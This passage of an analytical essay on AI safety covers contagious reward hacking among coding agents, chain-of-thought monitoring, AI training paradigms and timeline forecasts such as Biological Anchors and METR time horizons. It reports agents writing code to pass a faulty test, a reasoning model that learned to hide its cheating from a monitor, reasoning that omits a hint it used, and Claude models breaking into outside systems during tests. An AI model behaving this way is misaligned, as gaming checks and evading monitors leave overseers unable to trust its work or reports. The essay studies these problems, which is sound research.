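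The discovery matters for safety cases. Anthropic required a new assessment for nearly every newly trained version of a model, because a small amount of training can change its behaviour. It made an exception for very small updates that it didn't expect to affect alignment. Most researchers wouldn't have expected the small update in Betley's experiment to affect alignment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

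A second finding concerns groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. The study covered 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

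Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents get a working method from the record, as well as apparent permission to use it. Warnings from honest agents helped a great deal before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less afterwards.

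The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so it isn't clear how much of this would happen in ordinary work.

People had foreseen this finding much better than they had foreseen emergent misalignment. By 2016, researchers had identified reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, as a safety problem. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues warned that most of their safety arguments were impractical for large groups of AI systems, and they treated the risks from interacting systems separately. Vaid cites three earlier studies from 2026 in which reward hacking passed between agents. Vaid also predicted, based on research on human conformity, that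 accepted cheats would spread. The less obvious discovery was that a good reviewer provides little protection once other agents can see the rejected work.

### Do new dangers belong to old categories?

A defender of the existing list can reply that none of these additions is new. Emergent misalignment is a case of training that produces unintended goals, which MIRI and others had warned about for years. Contagious cheating is reward hacking in a group, and gradual disempowerment is a loss of human control. If every surprise fits an existing category, perhaps the categories are nearly complete.

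The descriptions fit, but they always will if the categories are broad enough. "AI does something harmful that nobody intended", for example, covers most possible accidents. Putting a new danger in a known category helps protect us only if the safeguards people built for that category also work against the new danger.

| New item | Older category | Do the older safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Unintended goals | Broad testing after training can reveal it, but removing malicious training data may not prevent it |
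| Contagious cheating | Reward hacking | Testing agents one at a time misses most of it, and rejecting cheats only partly stops it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of human control | Checking each model for dangerous goals doesn't address it |

The reply therefore works fairly well for emergent misalignment, if developers test widely after even small changes. It works less well for contagious cheating, because a developer could have tested single agents for reward hacking and found a rate of 7% without learning that the rate would be 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. It mostly fails for gradual disempowerment, because a safety case is usually about one system, and the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe could arise even if every system passed.

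Developers could find out how often their lists miss something by comparing each year's incidents with the previous year's list. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By September it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. None of the nine pathways in the 2025 report involved a model attacking an unrelated organisation because it had been told the target was simulated. That report covered an older and much weaker model, and relied on the model's unreliability on long tasks to limit the risk from unlisted pathways.

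## Will the current way of training AI remain the default?

Companies build almost all of today's most capable AI systems in roughly the same way. They train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Many people expect this method to produce general AI, meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. One reason they give is that no other approach has produced systems nearly as capable. A lot of safety research only makes sense for systems trained with this method.

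The recipe combines several ideas, though, and some of them have much stronger rivals than others.

### Which parts of the recipe have rivals?

The most basic part of the current method is training a neural network by gradient descent. A network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each number would affect the network's errors, shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats this many times. Since the fall of symbolic AI, no general-purpose system built in another way has been competitive. The closest alternative is evolutionary search, which tries random changes to the numbers and favours the ones that help. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues found that it worked better than reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, but they were using it to improve language models that gradient descent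 had already produced.

The transformer has a more serious rival in state-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known. A transformer compares each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples this part of the work. State-space models read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. They need much less computation for long documents, but the summary loses detail, and they are worse at tasks such as copying out a passage exactly. Several companies have therefore combined the two approaches. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), one layer in four compares words as a transformer does, and the rest keep a running summary. The developers of the strongest models publish little about their designs, so outsiders don't know how much of the original transformer those models still use.

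Text prediction has two kinds of rival. Diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and then refine it, instead of writing one word after another. Google DeepMind demonstrated one in 2025 that was much faster than the company's small conventional model and about as good at programming, but worse at answering science questions. It still learned from text, so the main difference was the order in which it wrote. World models are a bigger departure, because they learn from video, three-dimensional scenes or a robot's sensors to predict what will happen in physical surroundings. They are improving quickly in robot control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a success rate of 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, up from 28.6% for earlier models of the same family, and 46.2% on tasks with many steps, up from 10.9%.

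Even world models can use most of the current approach. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces one that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. The model is a transformer, and the company says it improves with more training computation. If a successor to Atlas overtook today's language models, training would no longer centre on text, but much of the rest of the approach would stay the same.

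The newest part of current AI training is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The usual alternative is to train a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this improved small models' reasoning more than applying reinforcement learning to them directly, but someone has to train the stronger model first. For work that no program can check, such as an essay, companies often still use reinforcement learning but have another AI model grade the result, which makes the score less reliable.

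Someone who says that nothing competes with current methods is therefore right about gradient descent and probably wrong about the transformer.

### Progress and the lack of rivals

People who expect present methods to lead to general AI usually argue roughly as follows:

1. AI has improved mainly because companies have used more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms.
2. Companies can go on increasing all three for years.
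3. Further increases will keep making AI more capable.
4. No other approach is nearly as good or improving as fast.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that better algorithms halved the computation a language model needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. At those rates, effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows about elevenfold a year. As evidence that this growth could continue, they cite a study which found that a training run with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 would be technically feasible by 2030.

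The first three steps have held up well since then. As far as outsiders can tell, the models that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026 were trained this way, with more reinforcement learning. Their success is direct evidence that the methods work, whether or not alternatives exist.

The fourth step adds much less. Suppose there is an even chance that present methods will lead to general AI, and that progress as fast as the past two years' was 80% likely if they will and 40% likely if they will stall first. Seeing that progress raises the probability that they will succeed from 50% to 67%. The lack of a mature rival by now was perhaps 95% likely if present methods are going to succeed, and still about 85% likely if they are going to stall, because so few people have worked on anything else. Taking this into account raises the probability only from 67% to 69%.

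The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so the lack of known alternatives to the current training method isn't a sign that the problem has no solution. As with the surveyors looking for a second route through the mountains, failing to find an alternative would be a good reason to trust the current method if the search had been thorough.

Shah and colleagues say that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in money, equipment and trained people, and that companies have less incentive to invest in alternatives while the paradigm keeps delivering progress. Both are good reasons to expect it to remain the default. They also explain how a better method could exist without anyone having developed it, although Shah and colleagues offer them for a different purpose. If the alternatives are weak because they lack investment, we can't treat that weakness as evidence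 that they are bad ideas.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper method becomes more valuable as training becomes more expensive, which creates some incentive to replace the current one. They also say that the lack of known alternatives isn't decisive, since the history of science contains many paradigm shifts and they can't claim to know everything that AI developers are doing.

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, which makes their conclusion easier to defend. They describe it as building on large-scale computation and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that use these more efficiently. Their two examples of a different paradigm are systems that hardly learn and the uploading of human minds to computers. AI that used no transformers and never learned from text could still fit the definition. They are therefore probably right that the paradigm will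 continue, but we can infer less about future systems from this than it first appears.

### What the sceptics say

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to text prediction. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he argued in a September 2026 talk that language alone will never bring AI into the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

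LeCun also thinks predicting every pixel of a video is the wrong goal. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact description of what will happen. Given a video of a glass falling off a table, a model might predict that the glass will break, without predicting where each splinter will land. LeWAM is a model of this type.

The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against LeCun if "dead end" means that language models were about to stop improving at intellectual work. They are hardly relevant if it means that language models won't learn to act competently in the physical world, because a model can prove a theorem without being able to pick up a cup. The progress in robot control is encouraging for him, but LeWAM's largest gains are over earlier JEPAs. Balestriero finds LeWAM only competitive with established methods when robots learn by imitating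 demonstrations. It also fails more than half of the tasks with many steps, and Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 found current world models brittle.

Other researchers are also turning to world models. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. As more people and money go into world models, the search for rivals broadens. If none has caught up by 2030, that will be much better evidence for the default than the lack of a rival was in 2024.

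Ilya Sutskever's objection is about how models learn. He helped create AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that the field was now returning to research, and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out".

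Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. People learn efficiently even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He takes this as proof that a better way of learning exists, though he allows that human neurons may do more computation than we think.

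This is a good argument that current methods aren't the best possible, but a weaker one that they can't produce general AI. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person may still become as capable if practice is cheap enough and someone can supply it for every task that matters.

Sutskever also gave a reason not to read much into the failure to find alternative methods. He said that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and there were now "more companies than ideas". He does not think a lack of computers explains this. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. When Patel asked how models could learn more as people do, Sutskever answered that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. If other companies are equally discreet, the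 absence of published alternatives is weak evidence that nobody has one.

He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The claim is hard to test because no amount of progress can disprove it until somebody specifies what is missing. He also estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, so a year of impressive results doesn't refute him either.

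By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion but hadn't released any notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing some of its secret research, and Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Its investment is mild evidence that the ideas are good, though Nvidia also profits when companies scale up. In August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. If the headline is right, even this alternative is a language model that needs a very large computer.

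The third source of doubt is a survey that accompanied a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses identified by the report's panel of 24 experts, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

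Some of this is now out of date. The panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were new. A model that can spend hours on an open problem and return a correct proof has evidently become better at sustained work, but that is little evidence about whether it can keep learning after its training ends. The survey question is also ambiguous. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean larger text predictors could say that reinforcement learning was what had been missing, and that the survey was right.

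The Decoder also reports that about 60% of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic. This prediction is difficult to score. Models now write and run programs, and researchers check many of their proofs with software that follows explicit rules. One could call this combination partly symbolic, but the symbolic tools are outside the neural network that controls their use.

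The survey doesn't identify an alternative to the current paradigm. Most respondents seem to have given a high probability to the catch-all, meaning that they doubted present methods would be enough but didn't agree on what would be.

### Why safety researchers assume that the paradigm will continue

In 2016, before chatbots were useful, Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" general AI, meaning AI that people could build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, most likely by reinforcement learning. He said only that there was a reasonable chance, which he put at more than 10%, that people would build general AI this way.

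Christiano's case was mostly about usefulness. Researchers could start at once, because they could already write code that might become powerful with enough computation. Their work would probably still help if someone found a new approach, since any advanced AI was likely to use many of the same techniques. Prosaic AI was also more probable if general AI came soon, which is when the work would be most urgent. He guessed that an hour of work might then be worth ten times as much as if AI came later.

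He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the most likely design for a future system has a probability of 25%. A researcher who assumes that design will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. The general limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design, so if that probability is 1%, the gain could be a hundredfold.

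Some people, especially at MIRI, thought that making prosaic AI safe was probably impossible. Christiano replied that this would be hard to establish because it means ruling out every solution anyone might find. He added that a convincing demonstration of impossibility would be very valuable, because it might persuade developers to try a different approach or coordinate with each other. MIRI nevertheless began working on the problem. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, from a 2016 talk, calls it plausible that future general AI will resemble present machine learning, and asks how to make such systems safe "if so".

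Nine years later, Shah and colleagues make a much stronger claim about likelihood. They call the current paradigm the most plausible route to highly capable AI, and they expect it to last beyond 2030. They also make this assumption for a practical reason, since they think nobody can plan how to reduce the risks without a basic model of how companies will build AI. Because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they favour safety measures that developers could add to their existing training at short notice.

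The practical reason for planning around the current paradigm would still apply if the paradigm were much less likely to last. A team that saw a 40% chance of a new paradigm might spend most of its time on the current one, because it wouldn't know what else to prepare for. But being easier to plan for doesn't make the current paradigm more likely to last.

Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled before AI became dangerous, much of their work would lose its relevance, but the danger would not arise. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach. The second mistake is clearly worse, and the lack of a known rival is weaker evidence against it than against the first.

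### Reasoning models as a test

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary text predictor. Its developers give it a problem, and it writes out a long series of steps before it answers. A program grades the answer, and the developers use that one score to make all the steps in a successful attempt more likely and those in a failed attempt less likely. DeepSeek published its own version of the method in January 2025, and other companies adopted similar ones. Reasoning models soon changed forecasts of AI timelines.

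Whether this replaced the default depends on which part of the method we mean. Companies still used gradient descent and the transformer, and they still started with text prediction. But reinforcement learning, which they had used mainly to make chatbots polite and helpful, became a major source of new abilities. Sutskever told Patel, citing what people were saying on Twitter, that companies now used more computation for reinforcement learning than for text prediction.

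Shah and colleagues treat reasoning models as somewhat more capable chatbots. Their definition of the paradigm already included learning and search, so by that definition the paradigm continued. Someone who in 2022 had described the default as "train a bigger text predictor" would have missed a large change, even though all its components were familiar. Machine translation changed in a similar way when the transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence.

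Most safety methods carried over. Developers could still test models for dangerous abilities, hire people to attack them, train them to refuse harmful requests and filter their answers. The written reasoning also gave developers something new to inspect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a weaker model could catch a reasoning model cheating at programming tasks by reading the reasoning model's written reasoning. But when they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that using a monitor's verdicts in training could teach a model to hide bad behaviour.

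The written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that included a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time.

Some of these methods depend on details that could change even if the paradigm, broadly defined, continued. In late 2024, for example, researchers at Meta trained a small model to do part of its reasoning in strings of numbers that it fed back into itself. If leading companies adopted this technique, a monitor could no longer read those steps. Shah and colleagues also set aside the danger that a model's goals might change as it reasons, partly because current designs give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning to make training faster. A successor to the transformer could remove that limit.

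| Safety measure | What it depends on | A change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's reasoning | The model reasons in ordinary words | Reasoning in strings of numbers |
| Setting aside changes of goal during reasoning | Current designs have limited capacity for step-by-step reasoning | A design without that limit |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Abilities stay much the same after release | A model that keeps learning |

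Sutskever hopes for the last change. He told Patel that a superintelligent system might be like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Testing such a system before release would reveal little about what it could do a year later, even if it were a transformer trained by gradient descent.

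## How far should one trust the only available forecast?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, finished a 169-page draft report, usually called "Biological Anchors", on when AI might transform the world. Her median estimate was about 2050. For several years the report was the most detailed forecast of its kind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that it was the best available method for making a best guess.

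He may have been right about that, but the best available forecast can still be poor. Enough time has passed to check how good this one was, and to ask whether its readers could have known that at the time.

### How Cotra arrived at 2050

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She split this into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for it.

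To answer the first question, Cotra used the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. But there are several ways to count the computation that "trained" the brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report, describes six, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
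| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that computes about as fast as the brain | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Genome | The same, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The three neural network versions differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. You can check a guess at the next word immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan was any good. Cotra considered times from one second to about 30 years, and thought this was the largest uncertainty in the report. She kept the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

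For the second question she projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was about a trillion times higher. At 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 30 years. The full calculation assumed faster growth before 2025 and limits on the trends later, but it gave a similar result, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

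Cotra also tried other assumptions. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her conservative ones a median of 2090.

### "For lack of anything better"

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with several forecasters. One invented character, Humbali, insists that an uncertain person should centre their forecast on a biological estimate "for lack of anything better", and complains that Yudkowsky is throwing away "the only base rate we have". Yudkowsky answers that a calculation of the wrong quantity is irrelevant even if nobody has calculated the right one. He adds that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali.

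Yudkowsky's main argument is that the date when general AI arrives depends on three things: how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph. Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about the third, and that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. To show how little we may learn from a biological quantity, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He says they use computation just as differently.

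Yudkowsky also had evidence from earlier forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Later forecasters replaced Moravec's quantity with the computation done by evolution, and Cotra mostly replaced that with the computation needed to train a network. Each thought the previous forecaster had picked the wrong quantity, while Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to use any biological quantity.

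The imaginary Open Philanthropy defends itself by arguing that earlier forecasters knew no better way to produce a mind than evolution, just as we know none better than gradient descent, so each estimate was the best of its time. Yudkowsky replies that such estimates are wrong in a predictable direction. People learn more efficient methods and rarely forget them, so the most efficient method known today probably takes more computation than the one people will eventually use.

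This is a good argument about the direction of the error, but it doesn't establish the size. It is also in tension with Yudkowsky's claim that the estimate is uninformative, since a number that is predictably too high gives us some information. He concedes this in the dialogue and separates the claim that the method would tell us very little about the date from his own expectation that AI will come sooner.

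A forecast, like a drug test result, is informative only to the extent that it depends on the truth. Suppose there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2045. If a method gives a late date 70% of the time when AI will come late, and 40% of the time when it will come early, then a late date raises the probability that AI will come late from 50% to 64%. If the method would give "about thirty years from now" in either case, the probability stays at 50%. The calculation doesn't depend on how many other methods there are.

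Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's method was of the second kind. He cited a half-serious law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that his own median was 40 years away. He also thought that Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would come between 2010 and 2020, had done rather well and come closer than most people, who ignored the possibility.

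### An upper bound, or a best guess?

Karnofsky had already offered a more modest reading of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that companies almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force training it describes. But if that training would work, then by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper method. The date when brute-force training becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI.

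On this basis, Karnofsky thought it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, when projects could afford even the amount of computation the evolution anchor calls for. He put the chance of its arrival at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

This reply greatly weakens Yudkowsky's objection, because one can set an upper limit without knowing how AI will actually be built. But the limit holds only if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and guessed that the existing GPT design would stop improving at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design probably would work. The models of 2026 make Karnofsky's view look much better, but companies added reinforcement learning to the design, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact guess.

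But an upper limit on a date gives no reason to think that the date is far off. Karnofsky wrote that he also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. The bounding argument couldn't support that view, but he gave separate reasons for it, such as the time it takes to assemble training data and the lack of any particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years. Cotra's text is ambiguous in a similar way. She explains why her figures could underestimate the probability, then adjusts for other considerations and treats them as a rough central estimate.

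### The number that Cotra had studied least

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thought Cotra had been right about most of the hard parts of her forecast. AI had improved through more computation and more efficient algorithms, roughly as she described, and companies had built the enormous data centres she predicted. But a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

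Alexander used John Crox's evaluation of a later version of the model, with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, because the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and each unit became 3.0 times as useful. Alexander says Cotra had expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year. That may be a slip, since 3.6 is also the actual figure for computation alone, and her long-run rates multiply to only about 2.5. The difference between expected and actual growth matters because small changes in an annual rate add up when compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude.

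| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to gain a factor of a trillion |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's long-run rates) | 30 |
| 3.6-fold (what Alexander says she expected) | 22 |
| 5.6-fold (Cotra's rates, with the actual progress in algorithms) | 16 |
| 10.7-fold (the actual rate) | 12 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes 14 of the 18 years between the first row and the last. Most of the remaining error arose because Cotra didn't account for companies spending longer on each training run. Tom Davidson's later model, published in 2023, allows for AI speeding up AI research. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

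Cotra had taken her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then reduced it to about 1.3-fold, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. If she had used the original figure, the 30 years would have been about 24. Most of the error in this number was therefore already in the data. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander explains that later research found progress to be up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

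Alexander later called this the only such study that existed at the time, but Cotra's report names another, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). She chose not to examine it in detail because most of it wasn't about machine learning and she found its results hard to convert into the form she needed. She added that there might be others, since she hadn't searched the literature systematically.

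So the search for other data was weak, as Cotra acknowledged. But adding the second study would have increased confidence in the forecast without making it any less wrong. According to a colleague's summary in the report, that study suggested that requirements halved every 13 to 36 months, which is similar or slower. The two studies may have agreed because both looked at well-defined problems on which progress was easy to measure.

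There were warnings about this number in particular. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a simple test of the number. If algorithms had improved at Cotra's rate since 2006, people could have matched any AI of 2021 using 2006 methods and about 50 times as much computation. He thought this was absurd, because 2006 methods couldn't make good use of so much computation.

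### One bad number, or a bad method?

Alexander concludes that a mistake in one parameter can ruin an otherwise good model. A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong argued that the method itself was at fault and that Yudkowsky had been right to reject it.

The reply compares the report to a Fermi estimate, which estimates an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying several rough guesses. If five guesses are each typically off by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. This works only if every guess has some connection with the truth. The evolution anchor, for instance, assumes that our average ancestor had the brainpower of a nematode worm, and the critic doubts that worms' computation has any bearing on how hard it is to build AI. On this view, one such number is a reason to distrust the others produced by the same process.

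Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. If we keep only the most plausible one, a network like the brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, the date barely changes. This means the worms did not cause the wrong date, but also that six anchors gave the forecast little more support than one would have.

Another criticism concerns how Cotra estimated the distance to the target. She compared human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and concluded that machine learning was about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore could not measure how good machine learning was in 2020. The flaw is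 real, but it affects only a small part of the twelve orders of magnitude.

Someone commenting on the review suggested that a date around 2050 may have sounded respectable, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithms had been higher. There was room to do this, since in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 after changing several other parts of the model. Alexander doubts this explanation because Cotra had so little data on algorithms to choose from. The claim is hard to test, but a forecaster can guard against the problem by choosing the inputs before calculating the date and not changing them afterward.

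The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. Yudkowsky had predicted that new ideas would overtake Cotra's calculation. The LessWrong reply says that this happened in 2024, when companies found that models improve if they spend more computation on each answer. As evidence, it estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander agrees that progress sped up in 2024, but thinks the change was too small to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

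Yudkowsky's essay sets a lower bar than either of them suggests. He wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would defeat the calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, which is much faster than that, whether or not we call reasoning models a new paradigm. So he was right that Cotra's calculation would overestimate the cost. But her framework included a parameter for this kind of progress, and a better value would have produced a much better date, so he was probably wrong that nobody could repair it.

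People who accept all this can still disagree about how much the report should have moved its readers in 2020. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started in 2025, one participant calls this family of models the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others that people have tried. Another replies that the clearest model of a subject can also be an unlikely one. Working out an unlikely hypothesis in detail shouldn't change our overall beliefs much, even if nobody has worked out any other so fully. The first participant answers that someone with almost no idea of the date can reasonably learn a lot from a crude argument, provided it has some connection with reality. This seems right, but it depends entirely on that connection, which has to be established by testing the model and not by comparing it with its rivals.

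### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Many forecasters now start from a different measure, the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, and it doesn't rely on biology.

METR paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and timed them. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

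GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 later reached nearly two hours. Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

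The date when the horizon will reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, depends on both the starting point and the growth rate.

| Starting horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | Months until the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 hours | 7 months | 25 |
| 14.5 hours | 5 months | 18 |
| 14.5 hours | 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 13 |
| 6 hours | 5 months | 24 |
| 98 hours | 5 months | 4 |

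Measurement error matters here as much as the disagreement about the trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. We can therefore see the trend over several years but not over a few months, and the most recent months matter most for deciding whether progress is speeding up.

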